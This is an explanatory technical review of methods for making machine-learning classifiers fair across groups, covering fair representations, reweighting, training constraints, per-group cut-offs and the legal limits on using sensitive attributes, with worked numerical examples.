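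In *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations*, Gitiaux and Rangwala (2020) ask when a finite sample can reveal the largest gap between groups that any classifier could produce. Suppose a representation turns each person's features into a unique code, with no pattern to which codes belong to men. An auditor who has seen 10,000 codes still can't tell whether the next one belongs to a man, so every test finds a gap near zero. A model with a complete list of which codes belong to men could still accept all the men and none of the women.

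Their solution is to add random noise to the representation, which makes different people's codes overlap. If r is the largest length of a representation vector before the noise, σ is the noise's standard deviation, and the sample contains n₀ and n₁ people from the two groups, an auditor can estimate the largest gap with an expected error of at most

2 · e^(r²/(2σ²)) · (1/√n₀ + 1/√n₁)

With 10,000 people per group and r = 1, the limit is 6.6 points if σ is 1 and 30 points if σ is 0.5. If σ is 0.3, the limit exceeds 100 points, so it rules nothing out. Stronger noise makes the check more reliable but hides more information that a model could use. But Gitiaux and Rangwala found no strong evidence in their experiments that noise made predictions much worse at a given level of fairness.

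### Changes in the population

A representation that is independent of S in one population may not be in another. Lechner and colleagues prove that any classifier that does not treat everyone alike has a large discrimination score in some population. The proof builds such a population from people in one group whom the classifier accepts and people in the other whom it rejects. In the experience example, a vacancy might attract only the two most experienced men and the two least experienced women. The men's repaired values are 11 and 16 and the women's are 5 and 8, so both men meet a ten-year requirement and neither woman does.

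Therefore, only a representation that gives everybody the same value guarantees parity in every possible population. Smaller changes in the population do less harm than this worst case. If the distribution of Z within each group shifts by at most 5 points in total variation distance, each selection rate changes by at most 5 points, so the gap between the groups can grow to at most 10 points.

A change in group sizes alone does not break parity on average. Lechner and colleagues describe a representation built from 10,000 people in one group and 20,000 in the other, which a bank branch then uses for 80 and 37 applicants. Selection rates are calculated within each group, so parity still holds on average if each group's applicants resemble its members in the original data. Parity can fail if the mix of people applying from either group changes.

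### The cost in predictive information

As described earlier, parity forces errors when base rates differ, and no representation can avoid them. Zhao and Gordon prove that the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates. In each group, a model must make enough errors to account for the difference between its selection rate and the base rate. If both groups have selection rate q and their base rates are p₀ and p₁, then

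error₀ + error₁ ≥ |q − p₀| + |q − p₁| ≥ |p₀ − p₁|

For sex in Census Income, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 19.45 percentage points, so at least one group has an error rate of 9.7% or more. The result does not determine which group that is.

A representation meant for every learner can lose more than this minimum, because it must remove any information that some model could use to separate the groups, even if the model a developer wants to use would have used that information harmlessly.

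### Error rates still depend on the learner

Independence from S fixes the selection gap at zero but leaves the error rates open. Suppose that groups A and B have 100 people each, and that a representation gives everyone one of three codes:

| Code | People in each group | Suitable in A | Suitable in B | Suitable in both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 30 | 30 | 75% |
| Q | 30 | 28 | 10 | 63% |
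| R | 30 | 2 | 20 | 37% |

Each code is equally common in both groups, so every classifier satisfies demographic parity. Two learners could estimate the same probabilities from these data and differ only in their cut-off:

| Cut-off | Codes accepted | Selected in A and B | False negative rate in A | False negative rate in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | P | 40% and 40% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | P and Q | 70% and 70% | 3% | 33% |

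The gap in false negative rates is zero in one case and 30 points in the other because code Q is a good sign in group A and a bad one in group B. Different base rates cannot be the reason, since 60% of each group is suitable.

Every classifier on Z would have equal error rates across groups if Z and the label Y were jointly independent of S. The share of people who are suitable and the share who are suitable but rejected would then be the same in every group. Joint independence therefore requires equal base rates. *Fair Representation* (2021) likewise finds that a representation can exactly satisfy seven group fairness criteria if they do not conflict, but can only approximately satisfy them if they do.

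Using one representation for several tasks is even harder. Lechner and colleagues consider two tasks in the same population, such as predicting who will repay a loan and who will do well in a job. They show that a representation generally cannot allow perfect predictions for both tasks and also guarantee equal error rates for every classifier, unless the groups have equal base rates in both tasks.

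A short argument explains why. If both perfect classifiers are available, each must also have equal error rates when someone uses it for the other task. Let p be a group's base rate for loans and q its base rate for jobs. The error rates then fix two equations,

p = b + (a − b)q

q = d + (c − d)p

where a and b are the shares of people suitable and unsuitable for the job who repay, and c and d are the shares of repayers and non-repayers who are suitable. These four numbers are the same for both groups. The equations describe two straight lines that cross at one point, so both groups must have the same p and q. The only exceptions are tasks whose labels are identical or exact opposites, when the lines coincide.

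### Causal pre-processing

Recent methods try to remove only the influence of S that a developer considers unfair. In *CausalPre*, Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2025) aim for what they call justifiable fairness, where the developer names admissible attributes and S may affect the outcome only through them. In their example of hiring for manual labour, an employer may consider physical strength, but men must not have an advantage over equally strong women. If men are stronger on average, the employer may still hire them at a higher rate, so this criterion is weaker than demographic parity.

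CausalPre estimates how the attributes would be distributed without the unfair influences, then changes the records to match. It does not need a complete causal diagram, which earlier methods often required. Zheng and colleagues say a general advantage of pre-processing is that any later task can use the data, whatever the model, but their formal guarantee covers only a "reasonable" classifier, meaning one that closely reproduces the relationship between features and labels in the processed data.

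Ordinary learners can violate this assumption. Suppose the processed labels depend only on strength, rising by 1 for each unit, and height, which is not admissible, has a correlation of 0.5 with strength. Both features have a variance of 1. A ridge regression with a penalty of 0.5 times the sum of the squared coefficients gives a coefficient of 0.625 to strength and 0.125 to height. Height now affects the predictions, although it has no effect on the labels in the processed data. This happens because the penalty is smaller for two moderate coefficients than for one large one.

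*Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2026) extends the approach to ambiguous or missing attributes. A zip code, for example, may indicate both race and the state of the local economy. The paper's method, LatentPre, estimates an unrecorded attribute for the local economy, assumes that it is independent of race, and uses it in place of the zip code's direct effect. The guarantee again assumes a reasonable classifier, and the independence assumption is wrong if race and the local economy are related.

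In *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) try to produce data from an imagined world in which S has no effect on the outcome, directly or through other features. In that world, the features and label are jointly independent of S, so every classifier that uses only these features satisfies both demographic parity and error-rate parity, whichever learner produced it.

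This is the strongest guarantee of the three, but it applies to imagined labels, so the error rates may still differ when measured against what people actually did. Calculating the imagined features and labels also requires assuming a diagram of causes and effects, and the decision to remove every effect of S is a moral one that cannot be settled with data.

Leininger and colleagues report that two existing pre-processing methods came close to the imagined world in simulations, where they could compare the results with the truth. On US mortgage records, for which no such truth exists, they checked whether adding a fairness constraint to the model still lowered its accuracy after the data had been processed. The constraint did not, which suggests that little measurable disparity remained, but this check cannot show that the assumed causes were right.

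## Correcting the learner or its decisions

A developer who trains and uses a model herself can measure the gap between groups in its decisions and correct it, so she does not need a guarantee that covers every learner. She can adjust the training data's weights and retrain, add a fairness requirement to the learner's objective, or give each group its own cut-off after training.

### Retraining with adjusted weights

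Kamiran and Calders calculate their weights once, before training. In 2018, Krasanakis and colleagues proposed adjusting the weights repeatedly in response to the model's results. Iosifidis, Roy and Ntoutsi (2022) explain in *Parity-based Cumulative Fairness-aware Boosting* that this method treats the recorded labels as biased and estimates the true ones by changing the weights while reducing the gap in error rates.

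Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, give a simple algorithm for equalizing selection rates:

1. Train the learner with equal weights.
2. Subtract the overall selection rate from each group's rate.
3. Multiply each difference by a step size and subtract the result from the group's coefficient λ, which starts at zero.
4. Give the group's favourable records a weight of e^λ/(1 + e^λ) and its unfavourable records a weight of 1/(1 + e^λ).
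5. Retrain, and repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

The ratio of the two weights is e^λ, so for an ideal model that knows S, the weights add λ to the log-odds of everyone in the group. In the earlier example with a continuous test score, 80% of group A and 40% of group B had a favourable label. With a step size of 4, the algorithm gives these results:

| Rounds of adjustment | λ for A and B | Selected in A and B | Gap |
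|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0 | 84% and 38% | 46 points |
| 1 | −0.91 and 0.91 | 76% and 49% | 26 points |
| 2 | −1.44 and 1.44 | 70% and 56% | 14 points |
| 3 | −1.71 and 1.71 | 66% and 60% | 6 points |
| 5 | −1.90 and 1.90 | 64% and 62% | 1 point |

With this step size, the first adjustment closes about as much of the gap as Kamiran and Calders' weights, which leave 27 points of it. The algorithm then continues, because it measures the model's decisions. The coefficients settle at about −1.95 and 1.95, which gives favourable records a weight of 0.125 in group A and 0.875 in group B, and unfavourable records the reverse. These weights produce the same proportions as Zeng and colleagues' method.

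Jiang and Nachum justify the weights by assuming that the true labels satisfy demographic parity and that the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as the amount of bias allows. Under this assumption, training on the weighted records is equivalent to training on the true labels, apart from a change in how common different features are. The data cannot confirm the assumption. If the groups' true base rates differ, the algorithm can still equalize selection rates, but it no longer recovers the true labels.

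They tested the algorithm with logistic regression on five datasets. Each cell gives the share of wrong predictions on test data, followed by the remaining violation of demographic parity in percentage points:

| Dataset | No correction | Post-processing | Constraint in training | Adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 9.41%, 3.49 | 9.70%, 0.68 | 10.46%, 1.26 | 9.63%, 0.56 |
| COMPAS | 31.49%, 20.45 | 32.53%, 2.01 | 40.16%, 4.95 | 35.44%, 1.55 |
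| Communities and Crimes | 11.62%, 42.11 | 32.06%, 6.53 | 28.46%, 5.19 | 30.06%, 1.07 |
| German Credit | 24.85%, 7.66 | 24.85%, 3.46 | 25.45%, 4.10 | 25.15%, 1.37 |
| Census Income | 14.15%, 11.73 | 16.60%, 1.29 | 20.47%, 1.98 | 16.51%, 0.37 |

Adjusting the weights left the smallest violation on every dataset. It was more accurate than post-processing on three datasets and less accurate on the other two. On Census Income, it worked less well when the model could not use S. The violation fell from 11.08 points to 3.34, and the error rate rose from 14.19% to 17.37%.

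Boosting can make such adjustments within a single training run. AdaBoost trains a series of simple models and, after each one, gives more weight to the records it misclassified. Iosifidis and colleagues' version, AdaFair, also measures the gap between groups in the combined decisions of all the models so far. If women's selection rate is 20 points lower than men's, the next round adds a penalty of 0.2 for errors on women whom the latest model misclassified.

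### Searching for weights

*Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* uses a genetic algorithm to choose sample weights, and compares them with equal weights and with weights from Kamiran and Calders' formula. The algorithm starts with 20 random sets of weights, each with one weight for every combination of group and label. It keeps the sets that give the best trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, mixes them, changes some weights at random, and repeats this for 50 generations. A run evaluates 1,000 sets by ten-fold cross-validation, so it trains about 10,000 models.

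In tests with random forests on 11 datasets, the evolved weights gave a significantly better range of trade-offs between accuracy and the gap in selection rates than either Kamiran and Calders' weights or equal weights on 10 datasets. When the fairness measure was based on false negative rates instead, the evolved weights were significantly better than both on only two datasets. Across all the datasets, Kamiran and Calders' weights were not significantly better than equal weights.

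The comparison favours the evolved weights, because a more varied set of models tends to score higher. The genetic algorithm produces 1,000 models with different weights, whereas the 1,000 models with Kamiran and Calders' weights differ only in their random seeds. The paper also selects the best trade-offs using the test data, which a developer cannot do when she has to choose one model in advance.

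*Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization* (Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel, 2026) presents a more structured way to search for weights, a bilevel method called BADR that solves one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem trains a model to minimise a weighted average of the groups' losses, and the outer problem chooses the group weights that minimise a given measure of unfairness. To save time, BADR updates the model and the weights together.

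In the earlier example of one linear model for two groups, the correct slope was 1 for group A and 3 for group B, and ordinary training gave 2.6, with mean squared errors of 2.56 for A and 0.64 for B. If group A's loss counts twice as much as group B's, the slope becomes 2.33 and both errors are 1.78. A slope of 5 would also make the errors equal, but at 16 each. Training with a strong penalty on the difference between the errors can get stuck near 5 if it starts above that value. A weighted average of the two losses always has its minimum between 1 and 3, where the solution is Pareto efficient, meaning that neither group's error can fall without the other's rising.

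Tanji and colleagues found the same problem with fairness penalties in logistic regressions on three samples of US employment data. The penalised models were inefficient, meaning that a different model could have reduced one group's loss without increasing the other's. In their experiments, BADR scored better on the chosen fairness measure than other efficient methods, and its predictions were no less accurate.

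Tanji and colleagues' efficiency guarantee requires weights that depend only on the group. If a learner can fit each group separately, such weights change nothing, and any gap in selection rates remains. Weights that also depend on the label can close such a gap, but the guarantee does not cover them. An earlier bilevel method by Zhao, Broelemann and colleagues (2024) chooses sample weights for a different goal, sufficiency, which requires a given prediction to mean the same chance of a favourable outcome in every group.

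### Weights for one learner and weights for the data

Weights chosen by retraining suit the learner that the developer used. In the example with the continuous test score, weights of 0.125 and 0.875 close the gap for an ideal model that has S as an input. If another developer uses the same weighted data to train a model whose only input is the test score, that model selects 77% of group A and 51% of group B. This gap of about 26 points is almost as large as the 27-point gap without weights. The model cannot apply different cut-offs to the two groups, so the weights only lower the shared cut-off slightly.

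In *Fair WASP*, Xiong, Dalmasso and colleagues (2023) choose weights without using a model. Their method, FairWASP, looks for the weighted data closest to the original that keep each group's rate of favourable labels within a chosen margin of the overall rate. It measures closeness by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total distance that weight must move between records to turn one dataset into the other. They proved that, under a mild condition, whole-number weights are as good as any others, so FairWASP can duplicate and delete records without the random draws of uniform sampling.

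Suppose that the distance between two records is the number of columns in which they differ, and that the groups' rates have to be exactly equal. For the ten job applicants, the best solution has two parts:

- Delete a native man who finished high school and got a board job, and duplicate the native woman with the same record. They differ only in sex, so the distance is 1.
- Delete a rejected non-native woman with a university degree, and duplicate the rejected non-native man with a degree. They differ in sex and job type, so the distance is 2.

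Three of five men and three of five women then have a favourable label. The acceptance rates for natives and non-natives remain 83% and 25%, whereas Kamiran and Calders' weights widened that gap. FairWASP does not guarantee that gaps stay the same for attributes it was not set to balance, but moving weight between similar records makes large side effects less likely.

FairWASP's weights depend only on the data, so a dataset's owner can calculate them once for many users, but the weights cannot correct a gap that a particular learner adds. Xiong and colleagues report that FairWASP was competitive with existing pre-processing methods at reducing disparities while preserving accuracy.

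### Penalties and constraints in training

A developer can also change what the learner minimises. The prejudice remover, which Kamishima and colleagues introduced in 2012, adds a penalty to the loss of a logistic regression:

loss + η × I(Ŷ; S)

Here I is the mutual information between the prediction and the sensitive attribute, which is zero when they are independent, and η sets the strength of the penalty. For two groups of equal size, selection rates of 60% and 40% give a mutual information of 0.020, and rates of 80% and 20% give 0.193. Tripling the gap raises the penalty almost tenfold, so it penalizes small gaps only weakly compared with large ones.

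Gradient-based training needs a penalty that changes smoothly with the model's parameters. A decision changes abruptly at the cut-off, so developers often penalise the predicted probabilities instead. This can leave the decisions unequal, as it did on the Dutch census data. Jiang and Nachum add that smooth approximations can have slopes close to zero over large regions, which makes training difficult. Adding a critic, as was done to reduce information about sex in image networks, also changes what the learner minimises.

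Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, avoid smooth approximations by turning the fairness constraint into a cost for each decision. Contradicting a label costs 1. For two groups of equal size, accepting someone from the group with the higher selection rate costs an extra δ, and accepting someone from the other group costs δ less. With δ = 0.75, the costs are:

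| Record | Cost of accepting | Cost of rejecting | Equivalent weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, favourable | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| A, unfavourable | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 |
| B, favourable | −0.75 | 1 | 1.75 |
| B, unfavourable | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Only the difference between the two costs affects the learner, so it can serve as the record's weight. These weights are exactly twice those that Jiang and Nachum's algorithm reaches in the example with the continuous test score, and they lead to the same decisions. A method that constrains the learner can therefore work entirely by reweighting, as long as the developer bases the weights on the model's decisions.

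If δ exceeds 1, accepting someone from group B gives a lower loss than rejecting them, even when their label is unfavourable. The equivalent training record then has a favourable label, so the method also changes labels.

The algorithm trains the learner with the current costs, measures the gap, adds it to a running total that determines the next costs, and repeats. The final classifier picks one of the trained models at random for each decision. In the example with the pass-or-fail test, this can equalize the selection rates, which weights alone could not do. A model that accepts everyone who passed selects 76% of group A and 48% of group B. If a second model also accepts the members of group B who failed, it selects 76% and 100%. Using the second model for 54% of decisions selects 76% of both groups, but two members of group B who failed the test can then receive different decisions. When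 there are few constraints, a developer can instead search a grid of costs for a single model, at some loss of accuracy or fairness.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that the random mixture has nearly the lowest possible error under the constraint, given enough data and a learner that finds the best model for each set of costs. Real learners only approximate that best model. A large network that fits every training label may barely respond to the weights.

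Agarwal and colleagues compared their method with Kamiran and Calders' reweighing and relabelling, and with post-processing, on Census Income, COMPAS, the Dutch census and data on law students. The learners were logistic regression and gradient boosting. Reweighing gave efficient trade-offs between accuracy and demographic parity, but often left substantial disparity. Relabelling was frequently inefficient. Post-processing reduced the disparity to a level statistically indistinguishable from zero, but sometimes had higher error than their method. Most methods greatly reduced disparity with little loss of accuracy, except on the Dutch census, where the error rate rose the most in relative terms.

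### Separate cut-offs for each group

Suppose that a trained model gives five men and five women these probabilities of being suitable for a job:

| Group | Probabilities | Accepted with a cut-off of 50% | Accepted with separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 95%, 85%, 70%, 60%, 30% | 4 | 3 (cut-off 65%) |
| Women | 90%, 65%, 45%, 35%, 15% | 2 | 3 (cut-off 40%) |

To find the cut-offs, the developer considers each possible selection rate, accepts the highest-ranked people in each group, and calculates the expected accuracy. If the model's probabilities are correct, a single cut-off of 50% should give 7.4 correct decisions out of ten on average. Accepting three people from each group lowers this to 7.1, because rejecting the man with 60% reduces it by 0.2 and accepting the woman with 45% reduces it by 0.1. Accepting two or four from each group would lower it more.

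Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed a version for error-rate parity in 2016. Error-rate parity is harder to satisfy because the two groups must have equal false positive rates and equal true positive rates. Suppose that at a false positive rate of 20%, a model finds 90% of the suitable people in group A but only 70% in group B. To match group B's rates, the developer has to make decisions about group A less accurate. She could ignore the scores of a random 29% of group A and accept one in five of those people by lottery. Group A's false positive rate then stays at 20%, and its true positive rate falls to 70%.

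Allowing the groups' error rates to differ slightly can make such lotteries unnecessary. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) shows how to find the most accurate cut-offs when these rates may differ by up to a chosen margin. In one of its examples, a margin of 5 percentage points removed the need for random decisions.

### A comparison of 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt also tested whether more complex methods improve on separate cut-offs. They argue that many earlier comparisons were unfair because researchers compared post-processing that made error rates exactly equal with methods that left some disparity, and because the underlying models differed in quality.

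"Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness" introduced "unprocessing", which takes a model trained with a fairness method and gives each group the cut-off that maximises accuracy, ignoring fairness. The accuracy of the resulting decisions shows how good the model's scores are. The paper then took the model with the most accurate unprocessed decisions and adjusted its cut-offs to reach each level of fairness.

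They trained about 11,000 models on six datasets, which ranged from 49,000 to 2.3 million records. Five came from the US census survey behind Folktables and were used for tasks such as predicting income, employment and health insurance. The sixth covered medical spending. For each census task, they trained 1,000 models using 20 combinations of learners and fairness methods, including Zemel and colleagues' prototypes and Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm.

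After post-processing, the most accurate model matched or beat every other model at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. The pre-processing methods gave poor trade-offs overall, and the prototypes achieved high fairness only with a large loss of accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm did well among the other methods, but took about ten times as long to train as ordinary gradient boosting.

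Fairness methods were still useful for producing good scores. On two of the five census tasks, the most accurate unprocessed model was trained with a pre-processing method that removes correlations with S. On a third, it was trained with a version of Agarwal and colleagues' method, and on the other two it was ordinary gradient boosting.

This is strong evidence for separate cut-offs when a developer wants equal error rates on tabular data and may use S for decisions. Cruz and Hardt did not test images, text or Kamiran and Calders' reweighing, and they measured error-rate parity rather than demographic parity. Their explanation is that adjusting the cut-offs is close to optimal when a model's scores are close to the true probabilities, as those from gradient boosting probably are on large tables. If they are right, cut-offs should also work well for demographic parity, but retraining may do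 better on small datasets or with a poor model.

### Using S to make decisions

Using separate cut-offs requires knowing every new person's value of S. *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (2016) explains that anti-discrimination laws typically distinguish between disparate treatment, where decisions depend on a person's sensitive attribute, and disparate impact, where outcomes disproportionately harm or benefit a group. In the example with ten people, the single cut-off accepts women at half the rate of men. The separate cut-offs remove this difference but reject a man whose probability is 60% and accept a woman whose probability is 45%, explicitly because of their sex. Kamiran and Calders ruled out such decisions partly because of this legal risk.

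Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm and retraining with adjusted weights need S only during training, although both can also use it when making decisions. A model that cannot use S has to rely on proxies, which explains why Jiang and Nachum's weights left a larger gap on Census Income in that case. An organisation that uses separate cut-offs for each group has to keep collecting S, which in Europe can make the organisation subject to the restrictions on sensitive data described earlier.

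Changing the training data can also raise legal questions. Jiang and Nachum warn that a court could treat training on altered labels or features as training on falsified data, and Xiong and colleagues say that altering customers' or patients' records may be unethical or even illegal. Both papers cite avoiding this risk as an advantage of weighting examples instead. These are computer scientists' readings of the law, and neither paper cites a ruling against a developer who altered labels.

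### Gaps that return on new data

Equal rates on the data used for the correction do not ensure equal rates on new data. If a developer uses 100 held-out records to set a group's cut-off for a 50% selection rate, the standard error of the actual rate is 5 percentage points. With 10,000 records, it is 0.5 percentage points. Agarwal and colleagues' guarantee for new people is also weaker for groups with fewer training records.

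*Boosting Fair Classifier Generalization through Adaptive Priority Reweighing* (2023) argues that giving everyone in a group the same weight also leaves many people close to the decision boundary, where a small change in the population can reverse the decisions about them. Its method gives more weight to records near the boundary, so that the model separates them more clearly.

A purchased model may also become unfair when the buyer's population differs from the one in the training data. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) gives the example of a hospital that buys a model to predict readmissions. The model finds an equal share of true cases among men and women in its training data, but not among the hospital's own patients. The paper proposes estimating the distribution of features that would minimise the disparity in the new population, then using it to repair the model's results. The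 hospital needs data on its own patients but does not have to retrain the model.

### When to change the data

Xiong and colleagues consider pre-processing useful when different people maintain the dataset and train the model, or when several models will use the same data. A statistics office that publishes records cannot measure the decisions of models that do not exist yet. It can publish weights or a resampled dataset, which may reduce disparities in many users' models, but only a representation independent of S would constrain every user's model.

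Pre-processing also makes sense when a developer cannot change the learner. Some commercial services accept a table of labelled records and return only yes-or-no predictions. The developer cannot add a penalty or set a cut-off, but she can duplicate and delete records before uploading them, then check the results. If the service returns scores, she can also set a separate cut-off for each group. Defrance and colleagues note that post-processing methods for yes-or-no predictions work for tables, images and text alike, because they use only the model's output.

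Biased labels are another reason to change the data, because cut-offs that equalize error rates achieve little when the recorded labels are wrong. If there is good evidence about which labels are wrong, correcting or reweighing them addresses the problem directly.

Combining pre-processing with separate cut-offs for each group does not always help. If reweighing leaves the ranking within each group unchanged, separate cut-offs select the same people with or without it. Pre-processing helps when it improves that ranking, for example by correcting biased labels or removing a misleading feature.

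A developer who both reweighs the training data and adjusts the cut-offs should choose the cut-offs on unweighted held-out records. In the example with the continuous test score, the reweighed model selects equal shares of both groups in the weighted data. Cut-offs chosen on those data would therefore not change, and the 27-point gap among real applicants would remain.
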